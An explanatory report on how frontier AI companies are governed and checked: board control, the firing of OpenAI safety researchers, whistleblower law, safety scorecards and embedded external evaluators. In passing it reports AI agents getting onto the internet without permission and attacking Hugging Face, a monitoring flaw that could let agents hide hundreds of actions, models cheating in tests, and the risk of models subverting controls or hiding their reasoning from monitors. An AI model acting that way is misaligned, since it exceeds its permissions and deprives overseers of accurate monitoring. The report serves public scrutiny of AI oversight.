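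Anthropic was trading on Nasdaq by 20 November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Its seven co-founders share a block of votes worth 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary investors therefore can't take over the board, however many shares they buy, which protects the company from shareholders who want faster launches.

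The arrangement gives less protection from the founders. Their special votes carry no right to profits, but each founder also held more than 240 million ordinary shares in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At that closing price, each holding would be worth roughly $21 billion. The founders may well care more about safety than about money, but they have a strong financial interest too.

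Anthropic's trustees can't fire the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to rely on the directors they had elected, or replace them with people willing to do it. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could lose much as OpenAI's board did in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. But the founders would need the employees' help, which gives worried staff some influence if enough of them agree.

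Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the committee's members when the company filed to go public were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about testing dangerous products, but neither man is an AI safety researcher, so they will need technical advice that doesn't come only from the executives they oversee.

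Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and corporate governance committee.

These arrangements govern who runs Anthropic. They do much less for a safety researcher who disagrees with her manager, because the trust has power over directors but not over her budget, publications or job. She would benefit mainly if the directors it chose wanted to hear from her.

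### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no comparable trust. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never publicly named its members. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Google DeepMind's safety decisions go through internal councils. In 2025, its chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a separate council on AGI safety. Under the company's framework, such councils approve the response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Their leaders are senior enough to get decisions carried out, but they work for the company whose models they are judging.

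Google's safety staff ultimately answer to Google's executives and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes. In 2025 the board had an audit and compliance committee but none devoted to AI safety. Google may be under less financial pressure to launch any particular model, because it earns so much from advertising. But a safety researcher there must go through more layers of management to raise a concern with a board member than one at OpenAI or Anthropic, and Alphabet has no body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to receive it.

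### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers who had spent the summer arguing about what outsiders should see. Tomek Korbak was on the safety team, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished. That summer, people at several AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with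 a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sending him a copy.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Inside the company, he raised concerns that the investigators wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, who ran research and safety, wanted to make sure they couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt, who also worked on the investigation, on the company's Slack and on Signal.

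On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source within weeks. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see his messages. About a week after the security team examined the researchers' phones, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

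Korbak, Balesni and Wang say OpenAI gave them different reasons. In posts quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself.

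Greenblatt and the three researchers all deny being the source of the leak. The researchers said in their open letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it never fired anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. It also said its staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India reported that the company had found a "pattern of misconduct".

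OpenAI hasn't disclosed what that misconduct was, what information the researchers supposedly mishandled or whether anyone outside received it. It also isn't publicly known who made the final decision, or whether the Safety and Security Committee saw the evidence beforehand. The three say they never received a written explanation. Companies often have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but those reasons wouldn't prevent OpenAI from giving them one.

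Wiblin thought the stated reasons for the firings were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. Later reporting makes another explanation more plausible, that OpenAI was frightened by a leak and fired the people closest to its chief suspect. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was just a bad investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". According to Zvi, Korbak had written publicly before the firings that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so, which is some evidence that the company tolerated criticism.

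OpenAI's motives may also have been mixed. It could have sincerely suspected a leak, found that staff had broken its messaging rules, and then punished three employees it considered troublesome for something it would have forgiven in others. Outsiders could test this only if the company showed how it treated other people who used Signal for work.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about weak security. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* reports his account, in which OpenAI reprimanded him for the memo, then looked for a reason to fire him, and told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if he hadn't sent it. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure. If his account is right, OpenAI staff could reach the board directly,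 but at some risk to their jobs.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but some staff probably do feel that way. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and a research leader told employees that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. At least one of the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule is clear, but it wouldn't reassure an employee who is already nervous about speaking to outsiders.

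### Agreements not to criticise the company

Until 2024, OpenAI could also punish people after they left. In May of that year, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement was confidential, so those who signed couldn't explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

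Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to take back shares, though Vox then published company documents containing the provision and his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. That July, it admitted that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them. It later promised in its safety framework not to use such terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

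In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six did so anonymously. The full text, which VentureBeat reprinted, asks companies to accept four principles:

- They would not enforce agreements that prevent criticism about risks.
- They would let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
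- They would allow open criticism that protects trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies have the most reason to resist the promise about publishing confidential information, because an employee could misjudge, in good faith, both the danger and whether the other channels had failed. But a company can make such disclosures less likely by providing a channel that works.

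OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Such a hotline is of limited use if the reports go to the executive whose decision the employee is questioning. That summer, a group of senators asked OpenAI who received reports made through its channels, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that no other leading AI company had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

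Some people were unimpressed by the warnings. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint, about a test of GPT-4 in India that Microsoft was still denying at the time. Critics had reason to find the evidence thin, but it was thin partly because agreements stopped former employees from saying more.

### What whistleblower laws cover

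The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while much of what worried them was legal. California partly fixed this with its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

The Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The Act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel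 and give updates on their response to each report, monthly to the employee who made it and quarterly to the company's directors.

Many concerns and people fall outside these protections. The Act wouldn't cover an economist who thinks the company is hiding evidence of job losses, or a researcher who finds that a chatbot leaves lonely teenagers worse off. A contractor wouldn't qualify, and an engineer outside the safety teams who notices a dangerous shortcut might not either. Other Californian laws may protect some of these people if they report a legal violation. The Act also gives no special protection to someone who takes a concern to a newspaper or a non-profit such as METR.

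The Act probably covered the jobs of all three researchers fired in October, and their warnings to a director or senior executive could have counted as protected reports. But a court might decide that a worry about future model designs was too general to count as a "specific and substantial danger", and conversations with Greenblatt would not be protected in themselves. If one of the researchers could show that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway, and it couldn't do so by citing an undisclosed breach of trust.

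A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. They can go straight to a public authority, and may go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public faces an imminent danger. The EU protects more people and more ways of speaking out than California does, but it generally requires a suspected breach of the law, so reporting a danger that the AI Act doesn't address may not be protected. The directive may also do little to help someone whom an American company fires in San Francisco.

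British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. It also voids any agreement that would prevent them from making a protected report. Anthropic's employees gained a further protection when the company went public, because American law forbids listed companies from punishing staff who report fraud against shareholders. A researcher who believed Anthropic had misled investors about its safeguards could use that law, though it would be an indirect way to report a dangerous model.

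### Legitimate secrets

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its model designs. Rivals would copy them, and so might foreign governments. Weeks before the dismissals, a man was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal. Safety is also an argument for secrecy in this case, because if Astra's technique makes models more capable but harder to monitor, publishing the details would help other companies build the models that Korbak and Balesni wanted everyone to avoid. Anthropic also tells its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR, even though it gives METR's staff access similar to an employee's.

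A company can keep those details secret without hiding the danger. A director or regulator doesn't need to know Astra's design to learn that monitors now miss more of its misbehaviour. The company can list in advance what staff must never share, name the outsiders they may talk to about everything else, and provide an approved way to send messages. Staff who broke those rules would have much less excuse, and the company would find it harder to invent a breach.

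An independent committee should also review any decision to fire someone from a safety team before it takes effect, except where the company has to cut off access immediately to prevent harm. OpenAI could have shown its evidence to the Safety and Security Committee in private and let the three researchers answer it. If the committee had agreed with the company, its members could have told the remaining safety staff that they had seen the evidence, which would have been more reassuring than a statement from the people who did the firing.

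## How outsiders check a company's safety work

A committee that has seen the evidence may reassure a company's own staff, but everyone else has to trust the committee. Outsiders can check a company's safety work in five ways, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest: compare what companies publish, test a finished model, review a company's own account of its risks, place evaluators inside the company, or persuade lawmakers to require an audit. The strength of each check also depends heavily on who chooses the evidence and who can block publication, so a good test of a finished model may be a stronger check than a tightly restricted visit by evaluators.

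### Public scorecards

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas for nine companies, using public documents and a survey it sent to the companies. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A) and kept each expert's marks confidential.

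The table gives the overall results and the grades in three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | B− |
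| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The Index is most useful for comparing what companies have promised. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. It also said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A journalist can ask the companies to explain either finding.

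The Index is much less useful for finding out what companies do in private. Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, more than in any other area, and the three leading companies got their best grades there. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and they took the last four places. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or companies that neglect safety may also be the ones that ignore surveys. Mistral objected that the Index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download. Such a company can't monitor its users as OpenAI does, so Mistral has a point, but it could still publish a safety framework.

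The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with many outside testers. OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet without permission in May, but nobody outside the company knew, so the ranking couldn't reflect it.

The graders aren't neutral either. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One panel member, David Krueger, described the companies' lack of progress on safety plans as "scandalous". A panel of industry engineers might have given higher marks, but it would have had its own conflict of interest.

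A scorecard can rely less on what companies disclose if its makers test the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched one covering 17 benchmarks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of attempts across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist is Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI made chair of its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The results may well be accurate, and Google's models came first on a different test, but readers should know about the connection when an OpenAI model wins.

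### Tests of a finished model

Companies often let outside specialists test a new model before its release. These testers can use methods the company didn't choose and discover abilities and faults it missed. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let several read the model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from testers' contracts. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Their confidentiality agreement covers anything an unreleased model produces, including what they discover by using it. If they found a serious danger in a model that OpenAI then decided to keep for internal use, they would need the company's permission to tell the public. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It has approved several, but outsiders can't tell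 how many it has rejected.

Outside testers can also have too little time. In 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Testers who start after the launch date is fixed have to limit themselves to a few questions. METR also said that testing a model's abilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

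An outside check that answers a narrow question can sound more reassuring than it is. On 9 July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Two days later, agents running Sol and an unreleased model began the attack on Hugging Face. The finding may still have been right, since Apollo had not declared Sol safe and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test that led to the attack. But someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI would have learned little from Apollo's result about what was happening inside the company that week.

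Even a careful tester may share control of the wording with the company. Under an unpaid agreement, METR tested how far Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this and said that it hadn't assessed whether the model followed its intended goals. Readers can allow for such limits when the tester discloses them.

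### Reviews of a company's own risk report

Some experiments are too expensive for an outsider to repeat. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might do with it. It then asked outside specialists to criticise the method, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

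Anthropic has gone further by letting METR judge whole arguments about risk. In early 2026, the company wrote a report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, and gave METR an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined both the argument and the redactions planned for the public version. METR thought the report presented its evidence clearly on the whole, but wanted more analysis in some places.

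A second review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim. METR didn't say that the risk was high, and Anthropic could still be right, but the public should be less confident than Anthropic was. In both cases METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the reviews seem to have influenced the company as well as its readers.

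The weakness of this method is that the reviewer starts from what the company decided to write down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic admitted in its August report, but his approval depended on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it". A reviewer can ask for more evidence but cannot easily ask about an incident nobody has mentioned.

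Redactions add to the uncertainty, because readers can't tell whether a deleted paragraph contained a trade secret or the main reason to worry. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where the text said otherwise, no redaction had hidden anything important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR, rather than the company, about the significance of what was removed.

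### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic as the first step in his plan for slowing AI development. On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match him and said evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR. An evaluator inside a company can follow a model through training, ask engineers why they made a decision, and look into an incident that no report mentions.

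Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that a redaction is unjustified, as long as METR doesn't reveal what was redacted. The six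 work apart from the rest of METR, and colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

Customer data, legal advice and the architecture of the models are off limits. Withholding the architecture could matter a great deal, because some new designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its rivals could leak its designs. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them.

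METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and won't need approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish if it does well. This gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

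In September, the consulting company Accenture became the first evaluator that Anthropic named. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and check whether they behave as intended. At the time, Anthropic described embedded evaluators' access as "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

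### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had tried a small version of this in the summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose any redactions on their own. The company says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

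On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI find and correct problems during training. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

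Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. Its agreement and METR's agreement with Anthropic both put six people inside a company, but they differ in almost every other way.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Agreed models, periods and questions |
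| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Information it can't provide for technical reasons, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence for them |

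Apollo's team will spend four months on its assessment, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on it:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
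- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining subjects. Each will describe its methods and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

The third claim is difficult to establish because nobody can read every record. If subversion occurred in one session in 10,000, an evaluator who read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, and would need to read about 30,000 to raise the chance to 95%. Six people will have to rely on software to search for suspicious behaviour. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, because a search that finds nothing isn't very reassuring if models can hide their reasoning from it. The search also covers only the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to.

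Suppose Apollo discovers that a training task rewarded a model for misleading its monitor, and wants to print part of the task as evidence. Under the redaction terms in Apollo's agreement, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the extract because it reveals a confidential training method, but not merely because the finding is embarrassing. Apollo could still publish its conclusion, say that it had removed evidence, and explain how much harder this made it for readers to judge the conclusion. The agreement is better in this respect than the one for the summer review. But it may be hard to prove that OpenAI's real motive was embarrassment, because a detail can be both embarrassing and confidential.

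A different rule applies to information from conversations. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had ignored a warning, Apollo couldn't publish this unless it found independent evidence, such as a log, or OpenAI formally attested that it was true. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, and a false attestation would be a serious matter for OpenAI. But the rule also means that the public may never hear something several employees know. The engineer might not speak at all, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

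METR had proposed a stricter standard the day before Anthropic announced its agreement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Apollo's terms meet that standard fairly well on disclosure but poorly on private interviews. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

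Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI had chosen credible assessors but said the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He pointed out that OpenAI had linked the programme to a White House agreement without mentioning the promise.

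The critics are right that the programme doesn't give outsiders the access an employee has. An employee can overhear a worried conversation and ask about it, which is how people often learn about problems they weren't looking for. The programme could still produce important findings, because Apollo and METR will see training records and intermediate versions of models that outsiders rarely see. Outsiders have also had very little evidence about how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The most interesting part of the programme may be Transluce's plan to study this in 2027, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

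### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator with full access may still hesitate to criticise a company that pays it. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted to exclude any organisation that an AI company owns or governs, or that has other significant business with one. They also wanted to rule out payment that depends on the findings.

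Anthropic announced Accenture's role on the same day. The two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture fails the letter's test on other business. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

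Accenture is much too large to need Anthropic's evaluation fees, but its managers' bonuses could still depend on one client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting to the listed companies they audit. AI evaluation has no such rule, and Accenture's arrangement is the kind that Congress decided was too risky in accounting.

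METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and is paying for its own work at Anthropic. David Sacks and others have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The concern is reasonable in such a small field, where an evaluator may have friends at the company or hope to work there. But METR has published a judgement on automated research that Anthropic would hardly have welcomed, and this is better evidence of independence than a funding policy.

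OpenAI offers to pay all the outsiders who test its finished models, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the result. That satisfies the open letter's rule on contingent payments, but a tester who wants another contract may still worry about not being invited back. Goodfire has a less common conflict of interest, because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing so much money is a good sign, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to assess a company that might buy it.

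The evaluators are also very small compared with the companies. Glass.ai counted at least 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, and the company has since moved many more people into such work, while METR has six people there. In 2024, METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from philanthropists. Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion on evaluation with Accenture, or about $200 million a year if it spreads the money evenly.

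"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right if the aim is to check everything. Six people can do useful work if they choose a few important questions and say which ones they left out, but the public can then conclude almost nothing when they don't mention a danger.

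### What the law requires

All the arrangements described so far depend on the company's consent. Anthropic could end METR's access, and OpenAI could choose not to expand its pilot. Laws could make outside access mandatory, but most American AI laws require companies to disclose information rather than admit inspectors.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to say how far they used outside assessors, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The disclosure puts some pressure on a company that used none. Large developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier California bill would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

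Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A reporting deadline helps only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible, so even if a company reports within 72 hours of discovery, other victims could remain uninformed for much longer than 72 hours.

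The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't remove the Commission's experts by ending a contract. But these rules mainly concern models on the European market, and may do little about a research model that a company uses only in its American offices.

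The main commitment in Washington is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. The Accord has no legal force and leaves companies a lot of room to decide what counts as an assessment. OpenAI has already said that its programme with the four assessors supports its commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

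Congress is considering three bills that would legally require outside evaluation: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR is the strictest because developers would need approval before releasing a model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, as Anthropic's draft would. If one passed, an evaluator who found a serious danger could report it to an official with the power to act, even if the company disagreed.
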